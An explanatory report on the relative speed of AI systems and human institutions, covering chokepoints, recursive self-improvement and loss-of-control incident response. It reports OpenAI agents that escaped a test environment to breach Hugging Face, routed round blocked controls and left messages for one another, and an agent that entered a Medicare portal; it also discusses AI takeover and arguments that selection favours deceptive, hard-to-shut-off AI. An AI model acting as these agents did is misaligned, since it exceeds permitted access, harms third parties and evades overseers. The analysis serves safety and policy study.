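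Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over and stay in control while people still did key physical tasks, perhaps with an AI directing them through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks such a society could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he hopes people would refuse to live that way.

### Who could close a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a step that few parties control and others cannot easily replace. How useful it is against machines depends on who can close it, how soon closing it would take effect and how much they would lose by doing so.

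| Action | Who could take it | When it takes effect | Cost to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the power to a data centre | Grid operator or owner | Once backup power runs out | Loss of the services it runs |
| Refuse permits for new data centres | Local or national government | When the sites would have opened | Investment moves elsewhere |
| Stop making or packaging AI chips | TSMC or Taiwan's government | Within months | Most of TSMC's growth; foreign pressure |
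| Stop selling and servicing lithography machines | ASML or the Dutch government | As machines fail and new fabs wait | Sales; fewer chips for everyone |
| Ban exports of critical minerals | China's government | As stocks run out | Sales; retaliation |

China has tried the last of these. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, a move many saw as retaliation for American limits on chip exports. It added controls on some rare earths in April 2025 and widened them that October. In November 2025, after a summit, it suspended the mineral ban for a year. A year later it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Its pause on the newer rare-earth controls runs only until 10 January, as The Straits Times' *China extends suspension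 of new rare earth controls until January* reports.

A government can therefore close a chokepoint with a ministry announcement, but keeping it closed is harder. China enforced the full ban for about 11 months and has since used it as a bargaining tool in tariff talks. It kept the power to restore the ban and still separately prohibits sales for American military use. Closing a chokepoint also encourages customers to find other suppliers, and American officials have been urging other countries to do so. Donald Trump claimed in November 2026 that the United States would catch up in rare earths within ten months. Freedom Bunker calls this too optimistic, given China's share of refining.

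China aimed these measures at a rival state. A government would find it harder to act against an AI industry that provides its own country with jobs, taxes and military power, but some local governments have been willing to do so. On 21 April 2026, Oklahoma City's council passed an emergency moratorium on applications for new data centres, according to Foley & Lardner. The council acted quickly and at little immediate cost, but developers can apply in another city, and the moratorium does not affect data centres already running.

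Cutting off new hardware has the same limitation. Suppose AI systems have a million accelerators and would double that number every year, but their suppliers stop selling to them. If the chips last six years and their ages are evenly spread, half a million will still be working after three years, compared with eight million without the cut-off. Having a sixteenth of the computing power could decide a contest lasting years, but the cut-off would do almost nothing to stop an attack that was over in a month.

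Electricity is the only chokepoint in the table that could stop a fast attack. An operator can disconnect a data centre within minutes, although backup generators may keep it running for a day or more. But the operator first has to know which data centre is involved. If copies of the model are running in several countries, all of their governments would have to cut the power, including any that hoped to benefit from the machines.

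## How quickly each side learns and adapts

An opponent that loses a supplier or a data centre will look for a way round the loss, and the faster it adapts, the sooner it will find one. Many writers treat this speed of adaptation as the machines' greatest advantage.

### The adaptation loop

Adapting to a failure requires noticing it, devising a change, testing the change, and putting it into use everywhere. Each step usually has to wait for the one before, so the slowest step largely determines how long adapting takes.

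Suppose the design of a new radio link takes one day and its testing takes nine, and the other two steps take no time. The loop lasts ten days. A designer that thinks 100 times faster shortens it to

1 ÷ 100 + 9 = 9.01 days.

The side with the faster designer completes about 41 loops a year, up from 37. Halving the testing time would cut the loop to 5.5 days without speeding up the designer.

Anthropic says it has run into this limit, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the slowest step once Claude models were writing most of the company's code. A company can remove such a delay by having machines do the checking. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review,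 and that about 50 cases reach a person. This keeps the process fast, but people see very little of what the agents do.

Faster thinking can also shorten the tests. If a simulation replaced eight of the nine days, the loop would take just over a day. But a simulation contains only what its builders knew to include, so it cannot show how a radio will perform against a jammer that the enemy has not yet used.

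### Many attempts and shared lessons

Machines can also get more out of each loop. If a proposed fix has one chance in a thousand of working, a single attempt will almost certainly fail. Among a thousand independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, applies this idea to code-breaking. Half a dozen mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, might produce one promising new way to factor large numbers in a very good year, at a cost of about a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand methods in minutes for a few hundred dollars. At those prices, the agents would be worth running even if each of their methods were a million times less likely to succeed than the mathematicians' method.

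The benefit of making many attempts depends on how easily the results can be checked. Anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying the factors together, whereas checking a new engine design means building the engine. The attempts also need to differ from one another. If a thousand copies of one model share a blind spot, their attempts may be little more useful than a single attempt.

Machines have a clearer advantage in spreading a fix once somebody has found it. Suppose 100,000 soldiers need a two-day course on a new kind of mine, and the army can teach 1,000 at a time. The last group finishes after 200 days. An operator could send the same lesson to 100,000 robots overnight. But what one AI instance learns during a task stays in that task unless the operator saves the lesson, checks that it holds elsewhere, and adds it to the other instances' instructions or trains it into the model's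 weights.

Fast deployment spreads mistakes too. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took days. Careful operators try an update on a small group first, which makes each update take longer.

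### Hendrycks's evolutionary argument

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, makes the broadest claim about machine adaptation in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that AI systems meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. Developers make many different models, build new ones from old ones, and copy the designs that succeed.

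Hendrycks argues that the speed of evolution depends on the number of generations, not years. AI systems might eventually change their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour, and so evolve far faster than people, whose generations last decades. He expects the most successful systems will be those that deceive, gain power and make themselves hard to switch off, because these traits help a system spread.

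How quickly a useful trait spreads depends heavily on the length of a generation. Suppose one system in a thousand has a trait that makes it spread 1 per cent faster per generation than the rest. Systems with that trait would take about 690 generations to become as common as all the others combined. That is about 17,000 years at 25 years per generation, less than two years with a new version every day, and more than 170 years with a new version every three months, which is roughly the time it takes to train a leading model. Real selection among AI products is much stronger than 1 per cent, because customers can drop a model within weeks. But an edit to a program counts as a generation only after something has tested it. If each version needs nine days of physical trials, there are about 40 generations a year, however fast the system can rewrite itself.

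The comparison with human births is also the wrong one for a conflict, because people respond to a new threat by learning, imitating each other and rewriting their procedures, not by genetic change. A fast-changing AI system's relevant rival is an organisation that also changes quickly. Hendrycks himself points out that ideas evolve much faster than genes, and his example of rapid evolution outside biology is the web browser, which human engineers patch every week.

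People also currently do most of the selecting. Companies decide which models to train and customers decide which to pay for, so selection could favour obedience, as it has in dog breeding. Hendrycks replies that buyers can select only for what they can see. A system that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful, and competition pushes companies to accept weaker safeguards. This is a good reason to doubt that the market will produce trustworthy systems, but it has less bearing on whether those systems could adapt faster than an opponent in a fight.

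The argument also conflicts with the case for identical copies. Hendrycks stresses that variety makes a population more resilient, as when farmers plant several kinds of seed so that one disease cannot destroy the whole field. A million instances with the same weights have the same weaknesses, and an opponent who finds an input that fools one can use it on all of them. An operator could avoid this by running several different models, but could not then pass on what one model learns simply by copying its weights to the others.

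### AI systems that speed up AI research

AI research should be one of the easiest fields for machines to accelerate, because most of the work takes place on computers and many results are easy to measure. If each gain sped up the next, the result could be the intelligence explosion that Good described.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong this feedback would have to be. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up while the number of researchers and the amount of computing stay fixed. In their model this happens when the product of three quantities exceeds one:

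(return to research) × (research gained from better AI) × (better AI gained from better algorithms) > 1

They estimate the first at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. For the third they use 6.5, the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, when the effective computing behind it rises by a factor of about 2.7. The middle quantity therefore has to exceed

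1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15,

which means that a model one point better must make research about 15 per cent more productive.

To see how close the industry was to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Around the time of the first model, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain, which works out to about 9 per cent per point, compounded (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). Reaching the threshold would have required more than a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, so they conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it seems to be strengthening.

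The paper's 9 per cent figure is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than the early ones did. The paper also acknowledges that its inputs are rough. It describes how AI could cause a "growth spurt" that later fades. If AI speeds up only one part of the work, the other parts eventually limit overall progress. For instance, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

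Anthropic's figures for 2026 at first seemed to fit this cautious reading. In September the company said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Anthropic found no measured area in which Claude worked fully autonomously. At that point the company had also found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

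A newer result points the other way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks its evaluators spent with the company's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause this. It attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, though it calls that share very uncertain.

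METR's figure was higher than an earlier company estimate of 1.7 partly because METR included models that Anthropic had not released (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Allowing for other doubts, METR thinks the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

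A laboratory could double its pace once and then stay at that speed, which would not be a self-sustaining acceleration. Anthropic employees told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier. Taken at face value, that increase would pass Cunningham and colleagues' 15 per cent threshold if the newer model were less than five points better. But METR treats these quick polls as very weak evidence. The gap between 12 and 1.9 could arise under Amdahl's law if AI sped up about half of the work twelvefold and left the rest unchanged. It could also arise if employees overestimated their own gains.

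Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the report as a sign that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without people, could be less than a year away. He calls this a naive extrapolation. METR did report no sign of a serious obstacle in the next 12 months, but it also said it had changed its mind several times about possible obstacles and had no confidence in that finding.

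Other results suggest that it is still hard to do AI research without people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Some of the gain may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. At 46 per cent, an agent would complete three such tasks in a row only about one time in ten, if its chances on each were independent. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent on monitoring training runs to 25 per cent on writing code for running models.

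Coming up with new ideas seems harder still for AI systems. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, after experiments costing thousands of dollars. The test covered only one technique, so it is weak evidence about research in general. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the OpenAI researchers who did the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its central ideas, but that some said they had developed ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with an AI assistant.

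A 1.9-fold speed-up is already enough to matter in a race between companies. If one developer makes two years of progress in a year while its rival makes one, the gap between them widens each year by a year of the rival's progress. But rivals are using AI in the same way, and any speed-up they share gives the leader no advantage.

### When the opponent adapts too

In a conflict, each side's changes create problems that the other side has to solve, so an innovation is useful for only a limited time. Suppose one side fields a new kind of drone every eight weeks and its opponent needs six weeks to counter each one. The first side has an edge three-quarters of the time. If the opponent learns to respond in two weeks, that falls to a quarter. The first side also has to build each new drone and get it to its units. If that takes four of the six weeks in the first case, most of its soldiers will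 have the advantage for only two weeks.

The war in Ukraine provides some evidence of how long adaptation takes. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told the US Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, an American satellite-guided artillery shell, hit 70 per cent of its targets when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, by his account, Russian jamming had reduced that to 6 per cent. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Ukraine had intercepted 37 per cent of Russian ballistic missiles that August but only 6 per cent in September, after Russia apparently changed how the missiles manoeuvre in their final seconds. Supplies of interceptors also vary from month to month, so the change in the missiles may not explain the whole fall.

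Some innovations last much longer. In 2024, Russian units began using drones that trail a thin optical fibre, so they have no radio link to jam. In early 2025 these drones helped cut the supply roads of Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region, and that March Ukraine gave up most of the territory it held there. Ukrainian manufacturers were by then making their own fibre-optic drones, and both armies hung nets over roads to catch them. The nets helped, but neither side could defeat the drones by reprogramming a jammer, as it might have done with a new radio frequency.

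The long-range air war followed a similar course in 2025. Russia flew its Shahed attack drones higher, out of reach of the machine-gun crews that had been shooting them down. Ukraine developed cheap interceptor drones that could fly that high, and Russia introduced faster, jet-powered Shaheds.

None of these changes gave either side a lasting advantage. By most counts, Russia captured less than 1 per cent of Ukraine's territory in 2025, despite a year of rapid innovation on both sides. Mines, artillery and shortages of soldiers also kept the front from moving, so adaptation only partly explains the stalemate. A more serious limit of the example is that both armies learn at roughly human speed. The war shows that similar opponents can cancel each other's gains, but not what happens when one side adapts in a day and the other takes six weeks.

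Large weapons programmes take years to adapt. Generous and colleagues note that the United States formally began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and that even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. They argue that defence planners have relied on science and weapons development moving at compatible speeds, and that AI will end this compatibility. If an opponent needed only a year to find a way to defeat a submarine, redesigning the submarine would take too long to be a useful response.

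They recommend instead that the country prepare many means of retaliation that don't all fail for the same reason, including designs it has developed but chosen not to deploy. A slow side can then respond without inventing anything during the crisis. They acknowledge that this preparation could also start an arms race, and it protects only against dangers that at least one of the prepared options can survive.

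### Software flaws and patches

Computer security involves fewer physical delays, so faster thinking should count for more. An attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. The defender has to write a patch that fixes the flaw and get the owners of the affected machines to install the patch.

Attackers have become much faster at exploiting software flaws. *How Low Can You Go?* (2024), from Google's security division Mandiant, put the average time between a patch's release and the flaw's exploitation at 63 days in 2018 and 2019, and at five days in 2023. The average includes attacks that came before the patch, so it does not show how long attackers need to respond to one. Owners are often slow to install patches. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that owners fully fixed only 54 per cent of the flaws it examined in firewalls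 and similar devices at the edge of company networks during the year, and took a median of 32 days to do so. A device that takes that long to fix is open to attack for about a month after the flaw becomes public.

Installation is usually the slow step in patching software. The WannaCry attack spread around the world in May 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited. The attack still disabled computers in British hospitals that had not installed the patch, and writing the patch faster would not have helped those hospitals.

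AI can speed up the analysis that both attackers and defenders do. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 77 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and patched 61 per cent, taking an average of 45 minutes per patch. But each published patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to locate the flaw. If AI cuts that work to minutes, anybody can attack the software's owners until they install the patch. The models behind the agent incidents of 2026 are much more capable than the systems in these studies, so the older figures probably understate how fast attackers are now.

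Defenders can install patches faster with automatic updates, at the risk of another failure like CrowdStrike's. A phone can restart overnight, but a power station or a hospital scanner may have to wait for planned maintenance. Once installed, a patch removes the flaw for good and the attacker has to find a different one, which is an advantage that armies lack. A software company can also use the same AI as attackers to search its code for flaws before releasing it. So far, faster attackers have gained temporary openings but no permanent control over the world's computers.

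A temporary vulnerability can still have permanent effects. If an attacker copies a frontier model's weights before the owner installs a patch, the patch cannot undo the theft. Faster adaptation therefore gives a more decisive advantage to an attacker who needs only one success than to one who must keep winning against an opponent who can recover and respond.

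## How quickly human institutions respond

When an attacker needs only one success, the defender has to stop the attack while it is under way. The time this takes has five parts: noticing that something is wrong (detection), finding out who or what is behind it (attribution), choosing a response (decision), bringing in the other people and organisations that have to take part (coordination), and carrying out the response (execution).

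Some responses can skip a step. A night guard who smells smoke can clear the building without knowing who started the fire. Suppose a company takes two hours to notice an intrusion, three days to trace it, a day to choose a response, half a day to bring in its suppliers and two hours to disconnect the affected machines. The whole response takes 112 hours, and disconnecting the machines faster would save at most two. If the engineer on duty is allowed to disconnect any suspicious machine as soon as the company notices the intrusion, the response takes four hours.

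### Slammer and the Flash Crash

On 25 January 2003, a self-copying program called the Slammer worm spread across the internet. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. At that rate, one infected machine would become 75,000, about the number Slammer reached, in a little over two minutes. The worm's traffic soon overloaded networks and slowed its spread, but it still infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Network operators blocked its traffic over the following hours, but by then cash machines had stopped working and airlines had cancelled flights.

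No group of people could have met and agreed on a response in time to contain Slammer. The owners of the machines could have prevented the infection by installing a patch that Microsoft had released six months earlier. They could also repair the damage afterwards, because the worm deleted nothing. If it had wiped the disks of the machines it reached, the same few hours of delay would have led to far more damage.

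In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the staffs of two American regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, an investment fund's program had begun selling $4.1 billion of contracts on a share index, and other programs sold in response. At 2:45:28 pm, after the contracts had lost 1.7 per cent in about 15 seconds, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in them for five seconds. Buyers came back during the halt, and the price started to recover.

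The exchange had set the trigger beforehand, so nobody had to decide on the day. But the safeguard covered only the index contracts. Individual shares kept falling for several minutes, and some sold for a cent. That evening, officials at the stock exchanges agreed which trades to cancel. Five weeks later, the SEC approved automatic halts for individual shares.

The exchange could stop trading without knowing what had caused the crash, but working out the cause took much longer. The regulators published their account after almost five months, and American prosecutors did not charge a British trader with contributing to the crash until 2015.

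### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

A response takes longer when people first have to understand what is happening. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, in an environment that it believed to be isolated. Most of the times in this table come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident:

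| Time in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to the test; they let it continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal server, and take it offline |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the open internet from the rebuilt server |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain confidential data from Hugging Face |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download Hugging Face's source code |
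| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing who is responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

The agents took more than three days to get from the open internet into Hugging Face's systems. People could have stopped them in that time without acting at machine speed. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, reviews 48 claims by other researchers about the character of cyber conflict. The attack on Hugging Face fits two of them, that individual moves happen at network speed and that whole operations are slower.

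Detection caused the longest delay. Eleven days passed between the agents' escape and the alert on 19 July, which concerned later activity inside OpenAI. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If responders had then taken five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests, as they did on 19 July, they would have had most of a day to spare. OpenAI's claim is plausible, but the company made it already knowing what to look for.

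An earlier alert might also have changed nothing, because staff had already seen two warning signs. On 27 June they traced unusual network activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they found the compromised server and removed the agents' access. The tests resumed two days later, and within about a day the agents were back on the internet. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and that leaders had not understood the significance of the messages agents were leaving for one another.

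A year earlier, RAND researchers Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) had described this gap in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. If OpenAI had had a rule that testing stops for a full review whenever agents take control of a server, the discovery on 5 July would have kept testing suspended for longer, whatever the staff on duty thought of the danger.

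Attribution depended on both companies. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Three days later OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced some of them. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI publicly named its own models five days after Hugging Face's announcement. That was quick for a cyberattack because the agents' owner had records of their activity and came forward, whereas a criminal group would have kept quiet.

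OpenAI had full authority over its own machines, yet it needed more than a week to shut everything down. By 23 July it believed it had stopped all work with the family of models that drove the attack, but on 29 July it found another version and shut that down too.

These later times come mainly from the company's own account. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

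### The Medicare portal

A second incident went unnoticed for much longer. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and obtained non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email a day and a half later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw after the weekend, on 15 September.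 The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI recorded it | up to 54 days |
| From OpenAI's record until its email | at least 29 days |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 9 days |

The government received nothing for the first 83 of the 92 days, so a faster bureaucracy in Canberra could have saved at most nine days. OpenAI has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*. A legal duty to report such incidents within, say, three days of discovery would have removed most of the second delay. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting.

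As far as anyone knows, the delay did little further harm, because the agent was not trying to stay in the system. An agent with a longer-term aim could have used those 83 days to prepare its next step. A victim can defend itself only after it learns of the attack, and in this case only OpenAI could have told the victim.

### Emergencies and legislation

After the breach, the Australian government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by its agencies. Information Age reports that the incident has strengthened the case for dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. The government responded within days of learning about the breach, but a law would come at least six months after the incident and probably much later.

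The European Union's AI Act shows how long a large law can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared about halfway through that period, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models. Most duties for high-risk systems would have started in August 2026, but an amending law moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will begin at least six and a half years after the proposal. A quantity that doubled every six months, as OpenAI's computing power did in 2024 and 2025, would grow about 8,000-fold in that time.

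Some of this delay has a purpose. Consultation finds mistakes before they become law, and companies need time to comply. But parliaments can work much faster. The British government introduced its 300-page Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. The emergency was obvious, and officials had already done the slow work of drafting much of the text years earlier, in case of an influenza pandemic.

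A danger from AI might not be so visible, so even a government that can legislate within a week might not see a reason to start. Hospitals were filling up when the British parliament voted, whereas ministers didn't hear that OpenAI's agents had been in the Medicare portal until almost three months after the agents had left.

### Asymmetric acceleration

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They argue that people would not think, talk or learn much faster, and many institutions would keep their fixed schedules. The effect would be the same as slowing people down while technology carried on at its usual pace. They call this "asymmetric acceleration" and contrast it with an equal speed-up of every historical process, which would only make the same events happen sooner.

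In one thought experiment, the technological changes of 1925 to 2025 happen at their actual speed, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of a normal waking day. People would still have had to decide what to do about nuclear weapons, antibiotics and the internet, with a tenth of the time to understand each one.

They also imagine squeezing that century into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to choose his reply to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

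This version overstates the problem because it also speeds up the ships and construction crews that set much of the pace in Cuba. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect progress to be uneven. Even so, officials could face many more decisions at once. If laboratories produced ten dangerous new technologies a year instead of one, a regulator would have a tenth of the time for each, even if each technology took as long to build as before.

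AI advisers could help leaders keep up. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this help to be significant, but think human brains and institutional schedules would still slow decisions. Schedules are probably easier to change than brains. In 2020, the American drug regulator held its public meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a rule requiring at least 15 days' notice may have been one reason for the delay. A government can shorten the notice period in an emergency, although the public then has less time to object.

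### A simulated cabinet

RAND has tested how American officials might handle an attack by AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise, beginning in spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the National Security Council, and a facilitator playing the national security adviser led the discussion. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later, when investigators had traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that were spreading around the world and had begun taking over factories.

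Fifty people took part across the four runs. Seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. The mix varied a great deal between runs, with eight of the ten staff in the last run and almost everyone in the third an analyst.

Attribution caused the most difficulty. If China had launched the attack, participants would see it as an act of war and want to deter further moves, for example against Taiwan. If the agents were acting on their own, participants would want China's help to lock down networks before the agents spread. They could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time, so they looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

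Participants then struggled to find out what they could switch off. Nobody had a list of the most vulnerable systems, and participants doubted that the government could order a selective shutdown quickly. Private companies own most of the machines, and some of the manufacturers are abroad. In one run, participants pointed out that the agents might control the telephone and internet networks that officials would use to organise the response. All four groups wanted an emergency channel to China set up in advance, since they would have little time to do it during the attack.

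The exercise did not measure how long any of this would take. RAND scripted the week between the two halves, so its length is not evidence of how fast real investigators would work, and a two-hour discussion cannot show how a government would perform over several days. The exercise is better evidence about preparation, because experienced officials found that they had no plan for responding to rogue AI agents.

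Institutions might also lack effective weapons. In a separate 2025 RAND study, Michael Vermeer examined three ways of fighting a rogue AI worldwide: specialised AI tools, an internet shutdown, and electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions. He found none of them dependable. Shutting down the internet would also cut off many of the people trying to organise a response. It is therefore much more important to act while the problem is still confined to a few data centres, where an operator can disconnect the power.

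### Limits and brakes set in advance

People can respond much faster if they do some of the work in advance, such as deciding which events require a shutdown and who may order one. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began writing such rules, including rules on who may pause an activity or isolate a system. It is also working on a mechanism that would automatically end a test if the staff it alerts do not reply within a short time. In July, the agents could continue until somebody intervened.

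*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends different responses to accidents and to deliberate resistance by an AI. For accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, it recommends automatic circuit-breakers like the one in Chicago, which work because disconnecting the systems ends the trouble. An AI that is deliberately resisting control would adapt to a fixed response, so the paper recommends a planned series of increasingly strong measures, each requiring authorisation. Governments would also have to remove the threat before lifting the measures, or surviving copies of the AI could start again.

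In practice, responders may not know which of the two they face. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face breach to agents trying to solve their assigned tasks, which sounds like an accident, but the agents found new ways round OpenAI's controls after it had blocked the earlier ones. Gruetzemacher accepts that the categories can overlap. In either case, it would be sensible to trigger the automatic measures that take little effort, then check whether they worked.

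Automatic safeguards are most useful when stopping does little harm. Suppose a safeguard interrupts a company's tests 50 times a year, 49 of them needlessly, and each interruption costs $20,000. The false alarms cost $980,000 a year, which is well worth paying if the one necessary stop prevents a $50 million breach. But a safeguard that needlessly cut off a country's electricity 49 times a year would itself be a disaster. Gruetzemacher suggests preparing reserves of food, medicine and power so that a large shutdown does less harm. Leaders would then be more willing to order one.

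Badly chosen limits can also make matters worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The markets closed early on two of the first four days, partly because investors hurried to sell before trading stopped. The regulator suspended the rule that week.

AI can speed up the parts of a response that people still have to carry out. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI helped detect the attack. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. It now advises other companies to have such a model ready before an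 attack.

The faster analysis shortened only part of the response. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The analysis did not reveal whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face's business is built around openly available models, so its advice suits its interests, but other defenders could face the same obstacle.

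A company can also slow down the machines. On 25 July, five days after it identified its agents, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model that had done most of the hacking, and of models derived from it. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader halt after other incidents and said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

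These pauses show that an AI company can act within days or weeks, without waiting for legislation, even with a great deal of money at stake. But a single company decided to pause and chose for how long, and its competitors did not have to stop. The July pause came 12 days after the attack ended, too late to prevent the breach, though it could prevent a repetition.

### Handing decisions to machines

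The more a defender tries to match the speed of machines, the fewer decisions people can make. If an attack takes ten seconds and a person needs a minute to judge it, either the person acts too late or a machine acts first. An organisation can require human approval and still leave the decision to the machine in practice, because an approver with a few seconds and no independent information can do little except agree.

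In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft and killed its crew of two. The Patriot system had wrongly classified the plane as an incoming missile. The battery's crew made the final decision to fire, but they had little time to question the classification. British investigators found that they had about a minute to decide.

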